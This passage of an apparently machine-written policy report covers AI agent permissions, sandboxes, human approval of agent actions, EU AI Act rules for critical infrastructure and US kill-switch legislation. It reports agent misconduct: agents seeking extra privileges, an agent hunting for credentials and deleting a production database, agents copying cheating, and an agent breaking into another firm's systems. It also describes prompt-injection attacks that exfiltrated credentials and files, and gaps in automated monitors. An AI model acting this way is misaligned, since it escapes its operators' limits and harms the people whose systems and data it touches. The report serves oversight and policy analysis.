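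Malik and colleagues call this "progressive trust", though access depends on the risk of the operation, not the agent's record. Riskier operations get stricter checks, and agents are always barred from the riskiest ones. The government agencies instead suggest giving an agent more independence as evaluations justify it. Microsoft's rule is easier to audit because nobody has to judge how much good behaviour is enough, but an agent with a year of accurate diagnoses gets no more access than a new one.

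Each team that owns a tool writes the rules for it in a readable text file, and other people review every change. The median rule change took 5.3 days before teams could write their own rules and 0.8 days afterwards. Speed matters for safety because an engineer who has to wait a week for a narrow permission will be tempted to request a broad one. But the rules are only as good as each team's knowledge of security, so Microsoft keeps some central limits that teams can't override.

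### What "zero unauthorized writes" means

Over eight months, Microsoft's more than 20 agents carried out about 450 operations a day, roughly 110,000 in total, and Microsoft recorded no unauthorised writes. The permission system also blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. The limits were needed because agents regularly tried to use tools outside their role after hallucinating that they had them.

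The zero is little evidence of how safely the agents would use write access to the core of the platform and to network devices, because Microsoft denies them that access and leaves those writes to playbooks. It shows that the ban held, with no known case of anyone getting around it.

An authorised write can also be harmful. If an agent misreads a fault and sends the right playbook to the wrong device, the write may still pass every check. The deletion of PocketOS's database was authorised in this sense, since the token allowed it. Malik and colleagues count 1,474 playbook runs but don't report how many made a problem worse. Even if none did, the true rate of harmful runs could be as high as about one in 500.

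Agents can also write to some systems outside the network core, including the tools engineers use to build and release software. The paper doesn't list what they change there. If those changes include code, an agent could still affect production when a person approves its change without reading it closely.

### When harmless permissions combine

Malik and colleagues concede that their system doesn't fully handle agents whose outputs feed into each other's work. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is not enough in such cases, because reviewers look at one permission at a time.

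In one of his examples, a company's treasury agent can write wire transfers and add entries to a signing queue. Its engineering agent reads that queue and a release manifest, which lists what goes into a software release. Neither agent's permissions look alarming, but an entry in the queue can unlock access to the manifest. An attacker who hijacks the treasury agent could therefore influence what the engineering agent does with a software release, without holding any permission in engineering.

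Parisel proposes a measure of how far apart two actions are within an organisation:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is the sensitivity score, from 1 to 2, of the more sensitive resource. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. He calls this distance the "compositional blast radius", although it measures how much of the organisation a pair of actions spans, not the damage they could do.

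Treasury and engineering both belong to the company's operations division, so D is 1. With a sensitivity score of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or 0.21875. Two resources with that same score are about 0.055 apart if they are in different parts of the finance department, and 0.875 apart if one is in operations and the other is in the legal department.

Parisel then draws a map of which agents can influence which. The treasury agent gets an arrow to the engineering agent if two things are true:

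- The treasury agent can write something that the engineering agent reads, or the two can message each other.
- The largest distance between the actions that this connection brings together reaches a threshold set by the company. For a shared file or queue, these are the first agent's writes and the second agent's reads.

An organisation meets Parisel's standard of "least autonomy" if it passes three tests. Each agent's reach, which includes the actions of every agent it can influence, must stay within a set budget. Someone must have explicitly permitted every arrow between agents. And no chain of influence may connect an approval with the access it unlocks, or connect areas the company means to keep apart. In the example, both agents are within a budget of 0.5 and the company has permitted the arrow between them, but they fail the third test. Parisel calls this "collusion", even if neither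 agent intends it.

The third test also detects the reverse case, in which the agent requesting access writes the evidence that the approving agent reads. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating from a shared record, which is a good reason to take such connections seriously.

The measure has large gaps. It treats reading a database and deleting it as two actions on the same resource, with a distance of zero, so it would not have flagged the danger at PocketOS. Its sensitivity labels cover secrecy and accuracy but not physical safety, so a water utility would have to add its own safety labels. The result also depends on judgement. In the example, the company has set its threshold at exactly 0.21875, and raising it to 0.22 would remove the arrow and the warning without changing anyone's permissions.

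Parisel offers the theory as a way to find arrangements worth reviewing, and it seems useful for that because there are too many combinations for a person to compare by hand. Twenty agents form 380 ordered pairs, and each agent may have hundreds of permissions.

### Permissions that expire during a task

Least autonomy concerns the permissions agents hold before they start work. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose adjusting those permissions during the work. They describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which stores software projects in repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. A common type of token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would be safer, but it would block the assistant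 if its next task were to repair a faulty build.

Under their proposal, the agent starts with a small set of permissions and can lease more, within a range that its owner has set. Leases run out by themselves. Each one also draws on a budget that refills over time, and the agent sees the price before it chooses a tool. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is:

cost per minute = (total power of the leased permissions) ÷ (1 − share of a forbidden combination already present)

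Read permission has a power of 1, write permission 3 and administrative permission 9. The forbidden combination resembles Willison's three dangerous abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing sensitive data, and sending information out or changing something.

Suppose the assistant has read public comments, which are untrusted text, so one of the three conditions is present. Leasing read access to the code costs 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository would add a second condition, so both permissions together would cost (1 + 3) ÷ (1 − 2/3), or 12 units a minute. In a simulated repair, the assistant reads first and leases write access for only six minutes, spending 93 units in total. Leasing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

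An agent cannot obtain the third condition, however large its budget. In a simulated attack, a hidden instruction leads the agent to lease access to eight private repositories, but the system refuses to let it publish anything. It still refuses after the leases have ended, because the agent may remember what it read. The same rule would block a programmer who legitimately wanted to move private code into a public project, unless the owner approved an exception.

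Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and haven't tested the proposal. The main uncertainty is whether agents would respond to prices. In a test they cite, 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of scenarios, so agents don't reliably limit themselves to the tools they need. The expiry dates and the ban on the forbidden combination would work even if the agent ignored every price.

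Microsoft hides tools outside an agent's role from the model altogether, rather than showing prices. That seems better for a fixed job such as diagnosing network faults, since a price list could show a hijacked agent where the sensitive data is. Leases suit a general assistant whose next task nobody can predict. But they offer little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds, and Parkinson and colleagues say irreversible actions should be forbidden or need approval every time.

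### How carefully people approve

Approval can fail because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users also started 25% of interactive sessions with the permission checks bypassed.

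A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence of how carefully people review requests. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

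An automated check, which uses another AI model to review each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. People caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, compared with about 16 expected if the two made unrelated mistakes. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only to 89.6%.

The testers were not protecting their own work, and an engineer whose database was at risk would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product and wants it to run longer without interruptions. But these objections don't easily account for a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

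The automated check, called auto mode, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious for a slower second stage to review. The check should block, for example, an agent that responds to a login error by searching for other credentials, as PocketOS's agent did.

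In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed about nine (17%). In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the PR's history. In the same test, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

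Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. That advice is hard to justify unless the review differs from an ordinary permission prompt, because testers missed six in seven dangerous commands. Users do, however, reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. They may reject plans because they dislike the design rather than because they spot a danger, but they do seem to read them. A company could ask people to approve a whole plan that states the target and the consequences in plain words.

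The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions, and that high-risk actions also need a person's approval. At least one of these agents should run on a different model, so that they don't all miss the same problems, as the simulated nuclear crew and its adviser did.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox avoids many permission requests by limiting what a program can reach. The one described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* lets Claude Code change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Within those limits, Claude Code can run commands without asking. Anthropic found that this cut permission requests by 84% in its own use.

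A sandbox needs to restrict both file and network access. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secrets it can read. Without file limits, it could change system files to escape the sandbox and then connect to anything. Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, a separate program checks each request to GitHub and then adds the real credential, so the agent never holds it.

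A test at Anthropic shows why an agent's environment needs limits even when its user is fully authorised. The company's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a researcher who tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt listed routine setup steps, but it also told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking the employee's rights would not have helped, because the employee was allowed to read those credentials. A sandbox that blocked the credentials folder or the outside address would have stopped the theft.

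Sandboxes also have gaps, and Anthropic has disclosed several. Its office assistant, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. Someone showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now rejects requests that carry any key except the one it issued to that session. Microsoft's parameter layer reflects the same lesson, that permission to use a service covers everything the service can do unless another rule narrows it.

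Another gap is that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the commands the program runs. Its file-editing tools and connected services work outside the sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user who wants to confine everything has to put the whole program in a container or virtual machine. But the isolation that contained Claude Cowork also prevented companies' security software from monitoring it.

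### Does the low-risk rule match practice?

Some of the largest technology companies already use agents in ways that go beyond the rule. Anthropic writes that giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services is now "routine", though it would have refused outright a year earlier. Microsoft's agents work on a network where one wrongly configured device could cut off millions of users. Their work is arguably low-risk because they can only read from the network equipment, but it is hardly "non-sensitive", since Malik and colleagues themselves list a leaked network map among the threats.

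The agencies' advice is also inconsistent. The introduction restricts agents to low-risk tasks, while the conclusion tells organisations to begin with such tasks and keep assessing. Much of the text in between covers approvals and credentials for high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk work would seldom take. A partial explanation is that a low-risk task can lead to a high-impact action. For example, an agent freeing up disk space could delete the wrong folder.

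Following the rule strictly can delay repairs. Microsoft's agents need an engineer with an active session, so they may be unable to help with a fault at three in the morning until someone logs in. Suppose an agent with write access could fix 100 such faults a year and shorten each outage by 20 minutes, saving about 33 hours. If one fix in 1,000 went wrong and caused a ten-hour outage, the expected downtime from mistakes would be one hour a year, and the agent would be well worth having. If the same mistake instead destroyed the network's configuration and its backups, and rebuilding took 30 days, the expected downtime would be 72 hours a year, and the company would be better off waiting for the engineer.

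The error rate is the same in both cases, and only the worst possible damage differs. Limits on damage therefore make it reasonable to give an agent more freedom. Anthropic makes a similar argument for sandboxes, saying that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight within it. The company has a commercial reason to favour more autonomy, but the argument holds for any owner who can test the boundary.

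The agencies recommend classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it, and choosing safeguards to match. A company could then let an agent restart a server on its own, require a second person to approve any change it makes to a router, and never let it delete a backup. This rule is better than the one in the introduction to the agencies' advice. It is also easier to enforce, because a permission system can detect a command to delete a backup but can't determine whether the task behind it is low-risk.

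## The European Union's rules for AI in critical infrastructure

Unlike the security agencies' advice, the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding. Companies may sell and use AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk" only if they meet a list of duties. For critical infrastructure, this class is narrow and depends mainly on a system's purpose. A coding agent with full system access to a cloud provider's servers may therefore fall outside it, even though the damage at PocketOS depended on what an agent had permission to delete.

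### What makes a system high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, these uses are high-risk because a failure could endanger many people's lives and health and disrupt ordinary social and economic life.

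The original Act offered two ways to qualify as a safety component. Either the component fulfilled a safety function, or its failure would endanger "the health and safety of persons or property". The Act didn't define a safety function, and lawmakers came to think that this could make too many systems high-risk. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made three changes:

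1. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, determines that purpose.
2. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance, automation or convenience is not a safety component.
3. Despite the second change, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component.

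The third change limits how much the rules are narrowed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the AI still counts if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. The third change mentions health and safety but not property, so it is unclear whether an energy-saving system would count if its failure could wreck a pump but not endanger people.

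Adding human approval doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The Act exempts some minor tasks, such as sorting documents. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's guide, says this exemption will probably matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a plant does more than a minor task.

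### What the provider must do

If a company sells an AI system that keeps the pressure in a city's water mains within safe limits, the company is the provider and has most of the duties under the EU's rules.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must maintain a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible before relying on warnings or training. For a system that controls pressure, that could mean using valves that close slowly instead of telling operators to watch for sudden closures. The provider must also test the system against thresholds it has set in advance. The Act gives no number for acceptable remaining risk, so the provider decides how much is acceptable.

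The Act requires the system to log events automatically, in enough detail for someone to trace a dangerous situation afterwards. It lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so the water company's supplier has to decide whether to record every reading or only the changes the AI makes.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Stopping a pressure controller is safe only if something else then runs the pumps, so a waterworks seems to need a fallback to comply. A stop button also works only if someone has time to press it, and a pressure wave that crosses a water main and back in four seconds is too fast for that.

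Accuracy must be "appropriate", and the provider has to state it in the instructions. A buyer should ask which measure of accuracy the provider used. The pump-fault detector in the earlier example found 99% of faults, but about 95% of its alarms were false.

The provider must also protect the system against errors and attacks, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to make the model produce wrong outputs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products. Under the 2026 amendment, a system that meets those requirements generally counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

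The provider checks its own compliance before selling the system. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. The water company therefore has to rely on its supplier's judgement, unless it pays for an independent test or a regulator inspects the system.

### What the deployer must do

The water company is the deployer, and has duties of its own. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
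- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell its workers before it starts using the system at their workplace.

The operator must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties turn several parts of the voluntary principles for industrial plants into law, but they don't set how often a crew must practise running the pumps by hand.

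If the AI causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider generally has to report the disruption within two days of learning of it. It is unclear whether a blackout that engineers repair in a day would count as irreversible. Other reporting rules apply if the AI injures someone or seriously damages property.

### Exemptions and fines

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights before they use it, but exempts AI used in critical infrastructure. The exemption makes sense for a pressure controller, which doesn't make decisions about individuals, but makes less sense for a system that chooses which districts lose power first in a shortage, since someone in one of them may depend on a medical device.

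Providers register infrastructure systems with national authorities instead of in the EU's database. This probably helps keep a list of targets away from attackers, but it also makes it harder for researchers to find out how much control AI has. National authorities also supervise these systems. The Commission's AI Office normally supervises a system if the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, but not when the system is for infrastructure. Authorities in different countries could therefore reach different conclusions about the same product.

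The infrastructure category excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity and AI that acts as a safety component in nuclear energy production. A cybersecurity tool that only warns staff about intruders can do little direct harm, but one that automatically blocks suspicious traffic could cut a control room off from its pumps. The European Commission reads the Act as leaving nuclear safety components to nuclear law, although AI in the ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear plant could still be covered.

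A provider or deployer that breaks its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a utility with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits, so a supplier with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger companies. Each country decides how far it can fine public bodies, so a city-run waterworks might not be fined for a breach that would cost a private operator millions.

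### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure. AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council explain that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. They judged that keeping the original date would have raised costs more than was justified. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, notes that the Commission was also late with its guidance on which systems are high-risk, which was due in February 2026 but appeared in draft three months later.

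These are good reasons to postpone the paperwork, since a provider can't follow a standard that doesn't exist, but weaker reasons to postpone the requirements for logging and for a way to stop the system. Engineers already know how to build both, and the cooling plants had a human override years before the Act. Lawmakers could have kept the August 2026 date for those two requirements and delayed the rest.

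The delay also has effects beyond 2027, because it gives suppliers 16 more months to put systems on the market before the high-risk duties start. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and so are further copies of the same model. A supplier that sells one pressure controller in November 2027 could go on selling identical ones for years without meeting the duties. A controller installed that month and kept for 15 years would still be running in 2042. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

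The exception could also lead suppliers to put off redesigns that would make their controllers safer, because a significant change would make all the duties apply at once. Whether retraining counts as a significant change will matter a great deal for systems like the chiller controllers that learned from new data every day.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and its consultation ran until 23 July. In early September, its *Critical Infrastructure* page still described them as a draft. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but suppliers and regulators are likely to start from them. In the draft, the Commission interprets the infrastructure category narrowly in two ways.

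First, a system is high-risk only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", a status that national governments give to important operators under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same pressure controller could be high-risk in a large city but not in a small town whose utility lacks that status, although a burst main would be just as dangerous to people beside it. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure covers whatever is necessary to provide an essential service and doesn't mention this status, so a court might reject the condition. Operators don't have to tell suppliers that they have the status, and can instead require a compliant system in the contract.

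Second, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Providers should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This gives plant operators a good reason to keep safety functions that work without AI, although a backup that nobody has tested for years perhaps should not count.

The table gives examples from the draft.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
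|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
| Water | Sensing pressure in a monitoring system | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
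| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load or shutdowns | Forecasting demand |

Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but AI that warns the control room of an impending outage is not. The Commission argues that a false warning would not create an outage. This argument leaves out missed warnings, which could leave operators unprepared if they have come to rely on the system.

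The Commission also concedes that bad forecasts of grid imbalances could affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply. It still excludes the forecasting system because the link to harm is indirect. Yet it includes a translation tool that helps a transport control centre talk to drivers.

### Three systems under the test

The table applies the rules to three systems, assuming that each operator is a critical entity.

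| System | Is it a safety component? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A controller that adjusts water pressure | Yes, if its purpose is to prevent harm or its failure would endanger people | Probably high-risk |
| An electricity demand forecaster | No, if other systems keep the grid safe | Not high-risk by itself |
| A general coding agent with access to a cloud provider's servers | Probably not, because its purpose is to write code and maintain software | Probably not high-risk |

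The pressure controller is easy to classify if its supplier sells it to prevent burst pipes. It is harder to classify if the supplier sells it to save electricity, because the draft guidelines exclude infrastructure AI that only optimises performance. Recital 55 also describes safety components as systems the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, but a waterworks needs something to control its pumps.

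The July amendment, adopted after the draft, supports the opposite conclusion because it includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A sudden rise in pressure can burst a water main, and a fall can draw dirty water in through leaks. The amendment, unlike the draft, is law, so the energy-saving controller is probably covered too, unless relief valves or other independent protection would prevent the harm. Still, it is strange that an AI pressure sensor is clearly high-risk while the status of the AI that controls the pumps is debatable.

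The demand forecaster is one of the Commission's examples of a system that is not high-risk. It could become high-risk if its forecasts went straight into a system that controlled the grid's protection, because the Commission would treat the two as one system. The Commission applies the same rule to groups of agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A supplier therefore can't avoid the duties by dividing a product into parts that look harmless.

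The coding agent passes the first part of the test, since cloud computing is on the list of critical digital infrastructure. It probably fails the second part, because it isn't meant to prevent physical harm and its most likely failures are deleted data and interrupted services. The draft counts only physical harm to people or damage to property, so an outage like the one at Amazon would not qualify. An agent that could delete every customer's database is therefore probably not high-risk, although the AI that controls a data centre's fire alarms is.

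One argument for including the agent is that a hospital may depend on the cloud service, so a deletion could injure patients. The amendment's wording on endangering health and safety might cover this, but the Commission's requirement of a direct link to physical harm suggests otherwise.

A general-purpose system may also be classed as high-risk because of how its provider markets it. The European Commission writes that if a provider presents such a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the system running a power station. A developer could avoid the high-risk class by excluding such uses in all its materials.

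A deployer can also make the agent high-risk by giving it a new purpose. If the cloud provider put the agent in charge of the fire alarms, it would take on the legal duties of an AI provider, including risk management and technical documentation, for a system it didn't build. The original developer normally has to help by providing information and technical access. Under the 2026 amendment, the developer doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A company that does so anyway could find it very hard to meet its duties as a provider.

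Even if the agent is not high-risk, the EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, requires cloud providers to manage risks to their systems, including through access control and backups. Those controls address the failures at PocketOS more directly than classifying AI systems by purpose does.

The Commission reviews the high-risk list every year and can add uses to it. It could add agents with the power to change or delete critical digital infrastructure, whatever their purpose, but it would have to show that they pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. The Cost Explorer interruption at Amazon would not be enough to show this.

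## Laws on switching AI off: Montana's Right to Compute Act and the US AI Kill Switch Act

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, but it mostly leaves suppliers to decide how. American lawmakers have tried to legislate for the off switch itself. In 2025, Montana's legislature considered requiring plant operators to be able to take the controls away from an AI system, though not necessarily to stop it working for other customers. It dropped that requirement before passing the Right to Compute Act. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop a model everywhere, but Congress has not passed it.

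### How Montana dropped its shutdown duty

State senator Daniel Zolnikov's bill, SB 212, is mainly about a right to own and use computers. It lets state and local government restrict that right only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) also put three duties on any deployer that let an AI system control critical infrastructure, even in part:

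- It had to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time.
- When shutting the AI system down fully, it had to consider the disruption this might cause.
- It had to "implement, annually review, and test" a risk management policy, including a fallback and a plan for running the facility without AI.

It is unclear whether "annually" applied to the testing as well as the review. Either way, the draft would have made it a legal duty to keep a working alternative to the AI, as the cooling plants did by choice.

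The version that the Montana Legislature enacted instead requires only that the deployer develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI framework. The act doesn't mention a fallback, a test or a way to switch the AI off. The deployer writes the policy after putting the system into service, and the act sets no deadline and no penalty for failing to write it. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

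A court might find a policy without a fallback unreasonable. NIST's framework recommends having a way to deactivate AI systems that misbehave, but a Montana deployer only has to consider that advice and may choose a different framework.

The duty also applies to fewer systems than in the draft. It covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same term for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, the duty might not cover AI that controls a pump.

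Even if it did count, it might be exempt. The act exempts AI intended for a "narrow procedural task", which could describe adjusting a valve every five minutes. It also exempts cybersecurity and networking technology, and systems that answer questions or make recommendations in natural language under a policy against unlawful content, so a language model that advises control-room staff would probably be exempt.

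Montana never enacted a requirement for an off switch in AI-run infrastructure, though summaries of the act sometimes say it did. A printing error may have contributed to the mistake. The enacted bill opens with the correct title, but a second copy of the title at the end reads "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy", probably because the strikethrough on the old words was lost.

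The act could also make it harder for a Montana city or agency to impose its own shutdown requirement. The draft listed the ability to shut down AI and return a facility to human control as an example of a compelling public interest. The enacted text replaced this example with making sure the facility develops a risk management policy. Because the list only gives examples, a city could still argue that an off switch is necessary, but it could no longer cite the list as direct support.

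In 2025, New Hampshire lawmakers proposed a constitutional amendment on the right to compute, and Ohio lawmakers proposed an ordinary bill. A constitutional right would be harder to restrict later than Montana's statute, which the legislature can amend at any time.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the federal bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into another company's systems during an internal test. Under the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the duties would fall on a company that meets all three of these conditions:

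- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that includes such a system.
- It makes that system available to others, for example as an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year. As written, they cover the largest developers but hardly any operators of infrastructure. A water company that uses a leading model to run its own pumps would have no duties under the bill, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone else. The cooling controllers that Google and Yokogawa built are specialised systems that probably cost far less than $100 million to train. A start-up with a dangerous new model would have no duties until the year after its revenue reached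 the threshold.

A company that meets the conditions must be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would have 90 days to write rules requiring this and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown, so the binding rules could be issued three months before the standards.

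The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) includes the ability to slow a system down among the requirements. In the bill, slowing a system down is only one of the options DHS must consider when it writes the rules. Others include disabling one capability and moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. DHS must also consider the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

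The bill has no other provisions on backups or disruption, so DHS could consider both and still require nothing. A developer could keep an earlier version of its model ready, but it can't install a manual pump control at a customer's waterworks or train the staff to use it.

### What would trigger an order

DHS could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident qualifies if the AI system does any of the following:

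- It sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

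The bill sets no minimum level of harm for loss of control. Its examples include a system that disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context" or changes its safety restrictions without permission. PocketOS's agent broke its operator's rules and deleted a production database, so its behaviour might qualify even though the company recovered its data. DHS is unlikely to stop a model used by millions of people over one such accident, and the bill requires the department's orders to be proportionate. But a developer would have to report every covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, and a broad definition could make serious incidents hard to find among thousands of minor reports.

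The advantage of a wide definition is that DHS could act before anyone died. But the reporting deadline means DHS may not hear about an incident for two weeks. The EU's AI Act generally requires a report within two days when AI causes serious and irreversible disruption to infrastructure.

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the OpenAI incident began in a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others. The bill might therefore not have applied to that incident, although Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to it. An agent inside a stranger's computers has arguably left the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing",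 so a developer could say that the exemption still applied. The AISI agents that targeted real people were also taking part in a test.

Before issuing an order, DHS would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify operators and users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. A hospital or utility that depended on the model would have no right under the bill to ask DHS to reconsider, and might hear about the shutdown only after it happened.

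The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its system would lose that amount in 25 days. The largest developers could afford to pay for much longer, though the government could also take them to court.

### Supporters, critics and prospects

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and he will have to reintroduce it in the new House, where Democrats will have the majority.

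The bill's supporters include the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, which all campaign on AI policy. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models because the government lacks a suitable power. That is a good argument for a dedicated procedure, whatever one thinks of the shutdown, because an emergency law can at least set out who decides, on what grounds and how a company can appeal.

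Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI down. Support in principle is weak evidence that voters would accept an outage caused by a shutdown. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to brakes, which let people drive faster. The comparison works for a coding agent but less well for a plant controller, because a car is usually safe once it stops, while a waterworks that stops pumping may leave a city without water.

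The Washington Examiner's opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) traces the AI Kill Switch Act to science-fiction scenarios and argues that it would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A more modest version of this worry is reasonable. If one command can stop a model for every customer, an attacker who gains access to that command can interrupt all their services at once. A developer could require several people to authorise a full shutdown, though this would make it slower in a real emergency.

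### The British amendment

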